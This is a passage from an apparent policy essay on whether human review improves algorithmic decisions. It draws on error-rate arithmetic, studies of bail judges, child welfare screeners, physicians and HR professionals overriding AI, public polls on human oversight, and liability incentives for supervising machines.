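Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the 50 errors fixes 20. If she also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, she spoils 38, and the number of errors rises from 50 to 68. She isn't a bad judge of cases, since she is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If the software improves, the same reviewer does more harm:

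| Machine error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 40 | 46 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |

The reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the software is wrong about 9% of the time. When a decision has only two possible results, such as approving or refusing a claim, review improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right.

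The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. At the 5% error rate, a reviewer who sees only refusals corrects 20 wrong ones and causes 38 wrong payments. If wrongly refusing a benefit is five times as bad as wrongly paying one, the corrections count for 100 and the wrong payments for 38. So a law that sends only refusals to a person, as the state health insurance laws do, can be worth having even if it lowers accuracy.

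### Bail judges who overrule the score

Bail courts are a good place to test overrides because judges have a narrow legal aim. They are supposed to release most defendants while limiting the number who miss court or commit new offences. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

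A judge may override the software because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which isn't a mistake about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. They also couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The researchers used this variation to estimate how all defendants at or below a given score would have behaved, relying especially on judges who released nearly all of them.

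The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by picking their overrides at random. Most of these judges overruled the software often, rather than rubber-stamping its recommendations as critics of human review often fear.

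The best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, which the algorithm didn't consider. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override the algorithm.

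### Child welfare screeners who saw the wrong score

The Allegheny County screeners whom Green cites did better. The county's software gives each family reported to its child protection hotline a risk score from 1 to 20. After introducing it in August 2016, the county discovered that a fault had entered zeros in parts of some families' records, so screeners had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether the screeners had followed the wrong ones.

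Screeners often ordered an investigation when the displayed score was mistakenly low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and to about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that the screeners were right, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

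Screeners found it harder to override a score that was too high. A very high score triggered a flag, and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Screeners chose not to investigate 43% of the families that the software had flagged by mistake, compared with 34% of all flagged families. The difference is real but not large. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a fuller analysis of the same events, found slight automation bias in these flagged cases. It also found that racial and economic gaps in investigation were much smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced.

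The screeners had several advantages over the bail judges. They knew what the caller had said, which the software didn't use, and they could open the county's records and see the history that the software had missed. They had also learned the job before the software arrived. The judges generally decided from a short report before a video hearing that lasted under five minutes. The report contained the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts, so the judges had little to check the score against. Screeners could also find errors by looking at the records, such as a zero for a family with six earlier reports, whereas judges had no way to look up whether a defendant would come to court.

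The two studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues used defendants' later behavior to compare the judges with an algorithm deciding alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared the screeners' choices with the score the software should have displayed. The second comparison doesn't establish that the screeners would have beaten a working algorithm, because people can be good at noticing a faulty input and still make worse predictions overall.

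A later trial in Colorado came closer to testing this. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children reported to a county's child protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could see an algorithm's risk score. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children. They also scored lower on a broader index of harm, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

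The teams achieved this without investigating more families with high scores. Their notes suggest that they used the score as a quick summary of a family's past and spent more of the discussion on what had changed. The algorithm never made decisions alone in this trial, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed alone, using assumptions that favoured it. The teams with the score did slightly better than that estimate, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that software can help social workers, but weaker evidence that involving social workers improves on using the software alone.

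### Experiments with people and software together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 laboratory experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human review rule requires. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

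The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI's advice improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone, little better than guessing, and 69% of the time with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

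Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, which fits the differences among bail judges. If they are right, staff would be least able to check the software that most outperforms them, making Bainbridge's irony worse.

Legislators also expect reviewers to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's research centre tested this in 2023 on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or repaid money in a game, and the professionals earned more if they picked good performers. Some professionals decided alone, while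 others saw recommendations from either a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account or a "fair" AI that didn't. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. When they decided alone, they somewhat favoured women and Germans. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and people who used it discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the nationality bias. The professionals often overrode the recommendations, although most would have earned more by always following them. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they picked its preferred applicant only about 55% of the time, but their overrides did not remove the discrimination.

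In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies on human oversight to protect fundamental rights. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### What newer models have changed

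Many of the best-known results on automation bias come from older or simulated systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly, respectively.

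The experienced radiologists therefore corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions (*c*) and replaced 17.7% of the right ones with wrong answers (*f*). The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, and at that error rate these radiologists corrected about as many suggestions as they spoiled. If only two had been wrong, they would have corrected about one and spoiled nearly seven.

Doctors at first gained little from a language model that outperformed them. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, the median diagnostic score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

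Doctors have since learned to get more from these models, or the models have become easier to use well. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. That comparison matters more for a review rule, because human review is supposed to improve on the machine.

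In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

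The AI's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those, so *c* was about 34%. The AI was right in the other 644, and the physicians reached a wrong answer in 67 of those, so *f* was about 10%. Because they introduced more errors than they corrected, they would have done better on average to accept every answer. The system ran on Llama-4 Scout, which was well behind the leading models. GPT-5 got about 93% of a larger set of questions from the same benchmarks right, so with GPT-5 the physicians would have had even fewer errors to correct.

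Pathologists in another recent trial rarely went wrong by following the software. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. The pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108, since they may have got some wrong anyway. Because the software's error rate was 2.3%, even a pathologist who caught 90% of its errors would improve on it only if she overturned fewer than about 2% of its correct predictions.

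Reviewers with less expertise may benefit most from AI but be least able to check it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased outputs removed much of the benefit.

In most of these medical tests, the doctor and the AI work from the same written case or image. In a clinic, the doctor could also examine the patient or ask another question, so the tests probably understate how well reviewers can perform. They are most relevant to reviewers who have only the same information as the software, such as a recruiter approving a ranked list.

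### What makes review more accurate

Giving reviewers evidence that the software didn't have has the strongest support. The Allegheny screeners had such evidence, as did the Colorado teams, whose algorithm didn't use the current allegation. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 study, in which AI predictions helped radiologists on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. These results favour California's requirement that employers corroborate some dismissals, rather than a rule that only requires a manager to look at the score.

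Evidence that the software supplies is a much less useful check. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong and a physician's first answer was right, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought one did. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying because a careful reviewer would look for a citation. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is hard to check independently. A reviewer therefore benefits more from access to the original file than from a longer explanation of the score.

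Having reviewers decide before they see the output has a weaker record, though Green considers it promising. Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments as mixed. In Chanda's study, all the physicians answered first, but in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer. They might have switched more often without that step, but the study had no group that skipped it. Recording a first answer is still useful because it lets the employer count how often the software improves or worsens a reviewer's decision.

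Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases is likely to reduce errors more than any training would. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain, including 30 of the errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overturns 4% of correct decisions would fix 12 errors and introduce about three if she reviewed only those 100, reducing the total from 50 to about 41. If she reviewed all 1,000 at the same rates, the total would rise to 68. Reviewing only the uncertain cases would also let her spend ten times as long on each without working longer overall.

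Few studies have tested dividing cases between software and people. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a method for dividing medical cases between software and doctors that was more accurate than either alone. But only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain in those three could have been due to chance. Referring uncertain cases to a person also misses the errors that software makes with high confidence, so somebody should still check a random sample of the cases it doesn't refer. Appeals can catch some of these errors, because people usually know when the software has a fact about them wrong.

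The form of the output also affects reviewers' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes the effect to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions, perhaps because a judge who followed a recommendation is easier to defend if the defendant reoffends. An agency that wants its staff to think for themselves could show them a risk score without a recommendation.

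More time should help reviewers, since earlier research linked time pressure to over-reliance on software, but it helps more in some cases than in others. In the Colorado trial, nearly all of the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the team's notes mentioned uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The discussions may have been long because the cases were hard, so this doesn't prove that longer discussions protect children, but it suggests that agencies should not give every case the same amount of time.

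Professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The feedback they get from ordinary experience can be misleading. A bail judge hears about it when a defendant she released commits a robbery, but she never learns that someone she detained would have come to court. If she learns only from the cases she hears about, she will probably become too cautious. An agency that tests its reviewers with planted errors should also recheck a sample of their overrides, because a reviewer could score very well on the test by overriding nearly every decision.

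### What accuracy leaves out

A reviewer who lowers accuracy may still give someone the hearing they are owed under the dignity argument. These experiments also can't measure whether the prospect of review makes companies more careful, because they keep the software fixed and vary only the reviewer. Review could make a lender less careful if it relies on reviewers to catch errors and tests its model less. Review probably deters carelessness better when the reviewer reports to a regulator rather than to the manager who bought the software.

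Reviewers can also discover faults that affect many people at once. Suppose a fault affects every case, and a reviewer has a 2% chance of recognising it in any one of them. If these chances are independent, there is about a 98% chance that someone will have recognised the fault after 200 reviewed cases. Correcting it then also helps people whose cases nobody reviewed.

Human review corrects faults in a system only if reviewers report what they find and someone acts on it. The Allegheny screeners worked around wrong scores one family at a time, but the fault stayed in the system for a while. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have spotted the fault if the software had displayed its inputs, although they might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records. Terry Carney's rulings against Robodebt changed little because the department ignored them.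 An agency that wants reviewers mainly to find such faults could have them examine 200 random cases out of 10,000, including both approvals and refusals, and require managers to answer their reports.

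## What voters want and what drives it

Human reviewers often make software's decisions less accurate, but polls in the United States and Europe show that most people still want a human to have the final say. The polls are less informative about how strongly people feel, because respondents don't have to accept the added expense, delay or errors that a human decision may bring. Experiments and people's own behaviour are better evidence of strength of feeling.

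### Who Americans want to decide

An academic poll in the summer of 2026 asked 5,154 US adults about many of the decisions that human review rules govern. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI alone decide whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI to play no part. Others would let AI assist but not make the final decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. The respondents were not a random sample, so the exact figures are uncertain even after weighting, but support for letting AI decide alone was so low that this uncertainty matters little for that result.

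Most laws that require human review match the view of respondents who would let AI assist. Respondents who wanted no AI at all would presumably find Colorado's act too permissive, since it lets software rank job applicants. Texas's ban on automated denials of healthcare benefits comes closer to what they want.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,397 adults by phone in March. Asked whom they would rely on to read medical scans if it were "proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human", 81% chose both AI and a human, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign that people don't trust AI.

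People who chose both may have assumed that two readers catch more than one, since the question compares AI only with a human, not with the two working together. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this assumption is often wrong when the AI is the better reader, but people who hold it wouldn't necessarily accept a worse diagnosis for the sake of human contact. Only the 14% who wanted a human alone clearly chose the less accurate option.

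Americans' acceptance of AI depends on the task. In a 2025 Pew survey, 74% accepted a role for it in weather forecasting and 70% in detecting financial crime, but 60% opposed any role in decisions about governing the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). People are comfortable with AI for impersonal tasks such as proofreading, but less so for diagnosing illness or driving taxis, according to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how far they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 23% trusted it a fair amount or more, while 64% trusted it little or not at all.

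People's objections to AI decisions don't always increase with the stakes, and may be strongest when people can imagine AI making decisions about them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. Only 51% opposed the military's use of AI to select targets, although a mistake there can kill people.

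### Where parties and countries differ

American Democrats and Republicans give similar answers about who should decide, but they disagree more about whether the government has done enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered the second question in a June and July survey of a probability-based panel of 1,320 adults.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
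|---|---|---|---|
| Want both AI and a human to read scans | 85% | 78% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Would refuse a job with an AI supervisor | 84% | 78% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Want strict regulation of AI | 62% | 57% | Rutgers |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Think government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

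The last two questions probably measure opinions of the Trump administration as well as of AI. The gap between the parties shrinks to five points when the question is about regulation in general.

In Europe, opinion varies more by country. The European Commission surveyed people in all 27 member states in April and May 2024 for Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025). Only 36% viewed the use of digital technologies, including AI, to select job applicants positively, while 57% viewed it negatively. Respondents were more evenly divided on using these technologies to allocate tasks and shifts, with 49% positive and 44% negative. Most (74%) supported a ban on fully automated decisions at work.

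In the same survey, 53% agreed that AI can make accurate decisions at work. If the same people answered both questions, at least 27% of respondents believe this and still want to ban software from deciding alone, so doubts about accuracy probably don't fully explain support for a ban. Agreement that AI can decide accurately ranged from 73% in Slovakia to 32% in Finland. But 80% of Finns think AI is necessary for boring or repetitive jobs, so their doubts seem to be about letting it decide rather than about the technology in general.

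British polls suggest that many people would accept automated decisions with safeguards. Of 3,513 UK residents surveyed, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). NatCen, a research organisation involved in the study, found that this view was common across the political spectrum. Procedures for appealing against AI decisions would reassure 65%, and more information about how AI had contributed to a decision would reassure 61% (UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*). Britain's new rule offers something close to these safeguards, including a right to contest the result.

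*Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports on an Opinium survey of more than 2,000 adults in Britain for the innovation charity Nesta. It found that 41% thought AI dangerous and wanted the public sector not to use it, while 40% trusted the public sector to use it responsibly. Because the question covered the whole public sector, the answers are only indirect evidence of views on AI in benefits decisions. A claimant might accept software that schedules hospital appointments but not software that stops her payments.

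### What people expect a human to add

Polls rarely separate the reasons people want a human involved in a decision. Someone may expect fewer mistakes, want a chance to speak, or think it is wrong for a machine to judge people. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments designed to distinguish these motives.

In the first, 1,710 Americans each read one story about John Smith, who loses his case. He fails to get a refund on a $2,500 camera, is refused bail on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

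Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.47 points. A hearing raised it by 0.30 and an understandable decision by 0.31. Using an algorithm lowered ratings about as much for the camera as for the manslaughter sentence, which is surprising if people mainly object to machines making moral judgments.

The second experiment used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. Using an algorithm instead of a human lowered fairness ratings by 0.58 points, while a hearing raised them by 0.29 and an understandable decision by 0.30. An algorithm with both therefore seemed about as fair as a human with neither. A human with both was rated fairer, so the result is most relevant to courts and agencies whose staff have no time for hearings.

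In his hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants thought this hearing made the process fairer, by about as much as a hearing before a human did. This complicates the argument that only a human can give someone a hearing.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs explained the lower ratings for the algorithm. The belief that it was less accurate accounted for 29% of the gap, and the belief that it was less thorough for 27%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether he felt he could make his case for only 2%. These estimates assume that nothing else influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which is a strong assumption because a general dislike of machines could easily have done so.

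If the estimates are roughly right, people want a human largely because they expect a better decision, though human reviewers often fail to deliver one. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Americans still thought AI performed worse than people on every task covered in both 2023 and 2026, including driving, medical advice and hiring recommendations. But the four beliefs together leave nearly 30% of the fairness gap unexplained, and some of that may reflect concern for dignity or equality.

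*Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, reports a survey experiment on legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that a decision was properly made. The experiment varied the importance of a public decision, the data used to make it, its errors and its oversight. Human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, even when they were likely to contain significant errors. The effect was largest for important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and healthcare.

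Conjoint experiments come closer to showing what people would give up to have a human involved, because respondents compare options that differ in several ways at once and researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. *Citizens' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Public Services* (Laszlo Horvath and colleagues, 2023) used this method in Britain to study attitudes to AI systems that process visa and parking permit applications. Respondents tended to prefer more human involvement, but they also preferred systems that were more accurate, cost less and allowed appeals. For parking permits, they preferred limited human input to giving officials wide discretion.

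In that experiment, human involvement did little to make inaccurate or expensive systems more acceptable. This seems to conflict with Waldman and Martin's result because the two studies measured different things. People may regard a flawed decision as more legitimate if a human oversaw it, and still choose a better system when they can compare systems. Voters seldom get to make that comparison, because a bill requiring human review doesn't come with an estimate of the errors or delays it will cause.

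People may also want a human reviewer because they hope to change the result. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites research suggesting that people find a human easier to communicate with and possibly easier to persuade. An honest claimant with an unusual case has good reason to want this, but so does someone the software rightly refused. The preference for human review is therefore partly a wish for leniency in one's own case, which taxpayers and other applicants may not share.

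### What people do when they have a choice

Few people seem to use the right to human review where they have it. Families suing UnitedHealth, for example, allege that hardly any of its policyholders appeal. People may not appeal because they are too ill, don't expect to win, or don't know they can. In April 2026, almost eight years after the GDPR began to apply, the Dutch data protection authority published a survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land.

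If people who receive automated refusals resemble the Dutch public, nearly 40% of them don't know they can ask for a person to review the decision. Better notices would help them. But about 60% do know, and without figures on how many of those people ask, nobody can tell how much ignorance contributes to low take-up. Low take-up also doesn't prove that people place little value on the right, since someone who never expects to appeal may still want the option in case software cancels her insurance.

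Americans are far more willing to use AI for their own purposes than to let it judge them. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026) found that 63% would like more say over the use of AI in their healthcare, and 53% thought they had little or no say. Yet in a survey on the same dates, a quarter of the 3,488 adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and nearly all who used chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful (Pew Research Center, 2026).

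These answers are consistent, because a patient can ignore a chatbot's reply about a rash more easily than an insurer's automated decision not to pay for her treatment. Some people may also consult a chatbot because they can't get an appointment, so their use of it doesn't show that they prefer it to a doctor.

Some customers seem content without a human. eBay has an automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, and Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that customers who have used it are more likely to return to the site than those who have never had a dispute. This may partly be because frequent customers have more disputes, but it suggests that the lack of a human didn't drive them away. Coglianese also expects many people to prefer automated government decisions to waiting years for a hearing.

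A lender could measure this preference directly by offering applicants a choice between an automated answer today and a human one in five days, at the same interest rate. If most chose the automated answer, it would be hard to argue that applicants want a human enough to justify the delay. They might still want a human to reconsider a refusal, so the lender should offer the choice again after refusing an application.

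### Whether a nominal human is enough

People often respond to a human's presence without giving much weight to what the human does. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had the final say after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Participants rated the third kind of decision just as fair as one made by a human alone, even when the human did very little checking.

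The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier summary of the research, explains that some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly. The judge's review closed the whole fairness gap between human and robot courts even when participants were told it was brief. But each participant saw only one version, and someone who compared a careful review with a two-minute one might well think the second less fair.

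Adding a human closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier summary, Black participants also saw less difference between human and robot courts to begin with. This may be because people who expect human judges to treat them unfairly find their involvement less reassuring. An older experiment by the law professor Ric Simmons, which Chen and colleagues cited in 2022, found that people were sceptical of judges who used predictive algorithms at all, so hybrid courts may not reassure people everywhere.

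An In-Mind article lists several reasons why a human who supervises in name only might reassure people. Patients may assume that a doctor who approves an AI treatment plan can explain it, correct it and take responsibility for it, even if she can do none of these things. Her presence can also make an unfamiliar process feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone. The article raises the concern that such a doctor could increase trust in the AI without improving its plans.

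Companies and governments that want the public to accept AI can take advantage of this. In *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours technology, a pollster discussing a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults observed that people are "quick to support AI adoption when a human is 'in the loop'" and someone clearly explains the use. An insurer could respond by giving its doctors time to read claims, or it could advertise that a doctor approves every refusal. Advertising would be much cheaper, and these experiments suggest it would reassure many customers just as well.

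Public support can sustain a rule that requires almost nothing of the reviewer. A legislator who only adds the words "subject to human review" to a bill may get as much credit from voters as one who also requires that the reviewer have independent evidence and enough time, and will meet less resistance from business.

News coverage can change this, at least for a while. Cigna's customers could not know how quickly its doctors refused claims until ProPublica reported it, and the controversy helped prompt stricter state laws. A requirement to publish how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change decisions would give voters similar information without a leak.

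### From opinion to statute

Even a ballot measure, the most direct way for voters to decide such a question, can produce a result that is hard to interpret. In November 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have kept a 2018 law replacing cash bail with assessments of each defendant's risk. About 56% voted against it. Some opponents objected that the algorithms would be biased, but the bail bond industry, which would have lost its business, had put the law on the ballot and paid for much of the campaign against it. Other voters may have feared crime or preferred cash bail. Judges would still have made many of the decisions under the law, so the vote was not a clear choice between humans and software.

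People sometimes react much more strongly once software has harmed someone they know. An applicant who has just lost her university place has much more reason to protest than someone answering a poll about algorithms in general. In August 2020, after the government had cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and within a week the government restored the teachers' grades wherever they were higher. The students wanted human judgment, but they also wanted better grades, which their teachers had generously given them.

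Most human review rules concern less visible decisions, and voters rarely choose a candidate because of them. The AI issue most likely to influence a local election may be data centre construction. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 44% of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area. Quinnipiac found that opponents' most common reason was the cost of electricity, which is unrelated to human review of decisions.

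Organised groups can turn a broad but mild preference into pressure for a particular law. The European Trade Union Confederation responded to the Commission's survey with *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*. The results it cited showed that people thought various workplace rules were important, including a ban on fully automated decisions, but not that they wanted a new directive. Article 22 already prohibits many of these decisions.

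In 2024 the EU also passed a directive that bars platforms from dismissing workers, such as ride-hailing drivers, by algorithm alone. Euronews (2025) reports that unions want wider protection because this law covers only the gig economy. Union members and officials will read the drafts and lobby over details that most of the 74% who support a ban will never hear about.

Broad support doesn't protect a rule from being weakened either. Nine months after publishing that 74% figure, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22, and there is little sign that voters noticed. Britain loosened its own rule in the same year that 72% of survey respondents said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Ministers could reasonably point out that people kept the right to contest a decision, the safeguard that 65% said would reassure them.

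American legislators have voted for human review by wide margins, but these votes don't closely follow public opinion. Democrats hold 30 of the 40 seats in the California Senate, so its 29–9 vote for SB 947 probably split largely along party lines. Nationally, however, majorities of both parties' supporters want strict regulation. The conflict between unions and business groups over the bill explains such a split better than disagreement among voters.

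Voters also have no firm view about which level of government should act. In early 2026, 52% of Annenberg's respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were unsure. Most of the new American rules are state laws, so a federal law that replaced them would not necessarily offend voters, as long as it still appeared to keep a human in charge. Only 8% of respondents in the summer survey thought government had done too much to regulate AI, so politicians take a risk if they openly oppose human review. Opponents can more easily argue over exemptions, deadlines and what counts as review, because few voters follow those details.

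## How jurors and judges treat harm done with machines

Where no statute requires people to stay in charge of software, fear of a verdict may still lead them to do so. How strong that incentive is depends on how jurors and judges divide fault between people and machines. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on judges and on mock jurors, who judge a hypothetical case as a juror would.

### When a wage costs less than a verdict

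Suppose a company's software injures *n*₀ people a year when it runs alone, and each injury costs the company an average of *L*₀ in verdicts, settlements and legal fees. With a human supervisor the figures are *n*₁ and *L*₁. If the supervisor costs *W* a year, she pays for herself when

*n*₀ × *L*₀ − *n*₁ × *L*₁ > *W*

A human supervisor of an automated system may save a company money by preventing injuries, or because jurors award less for each injury when a person was in charge. The second saving doesn't require the supervisor to make anything safer, so liability could give the company a reason to employ one who prevents no injuries. Liability could also discourage the company from employing a supervisor, if jurors award more when a person had the chance to step in and didn't.

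Keeping a driver in a robotaxi day and night would take about four full-time employees, who might cost $200,000 a year. If the car causes one injury every ten years and each injury costs the company $330,000, its liability averages $33,000 a year. The drivers would therefore cost about six times what they could save the company, even if they prevented every injury. If one remote supervisor at a time watches 20 cars, supervision costs only $10,000 per car each year, which is worth paying if it cuts the company's liability by about 30%. Liability alone therefore tends to lead companies to have one person watch many machines.

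By the same calculation, human review is harder to justify for loans and job applications. At $6.67 for ten minutes, a lender that refuses 10,000 people a year would pay $66,700 to have someone review each refusal, and would need to avoid at least that much in legal costs to break even. Most people who are refused a small loan lose too little to sue. A radiologist's mistake can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a few more minutes of her time are much easier to justify.

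The supervisor's employer also matters. A company generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so it gains little if jurors blame its safety driver instead of its software. It gains more if they blame an outsider, such as a customer at the wheel or a doctor with her own malpractice insurance. So a software maker has a better reason to insist that somebody else supervise its product than to hire supervisors itself.

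### Doctors who disagree with the software

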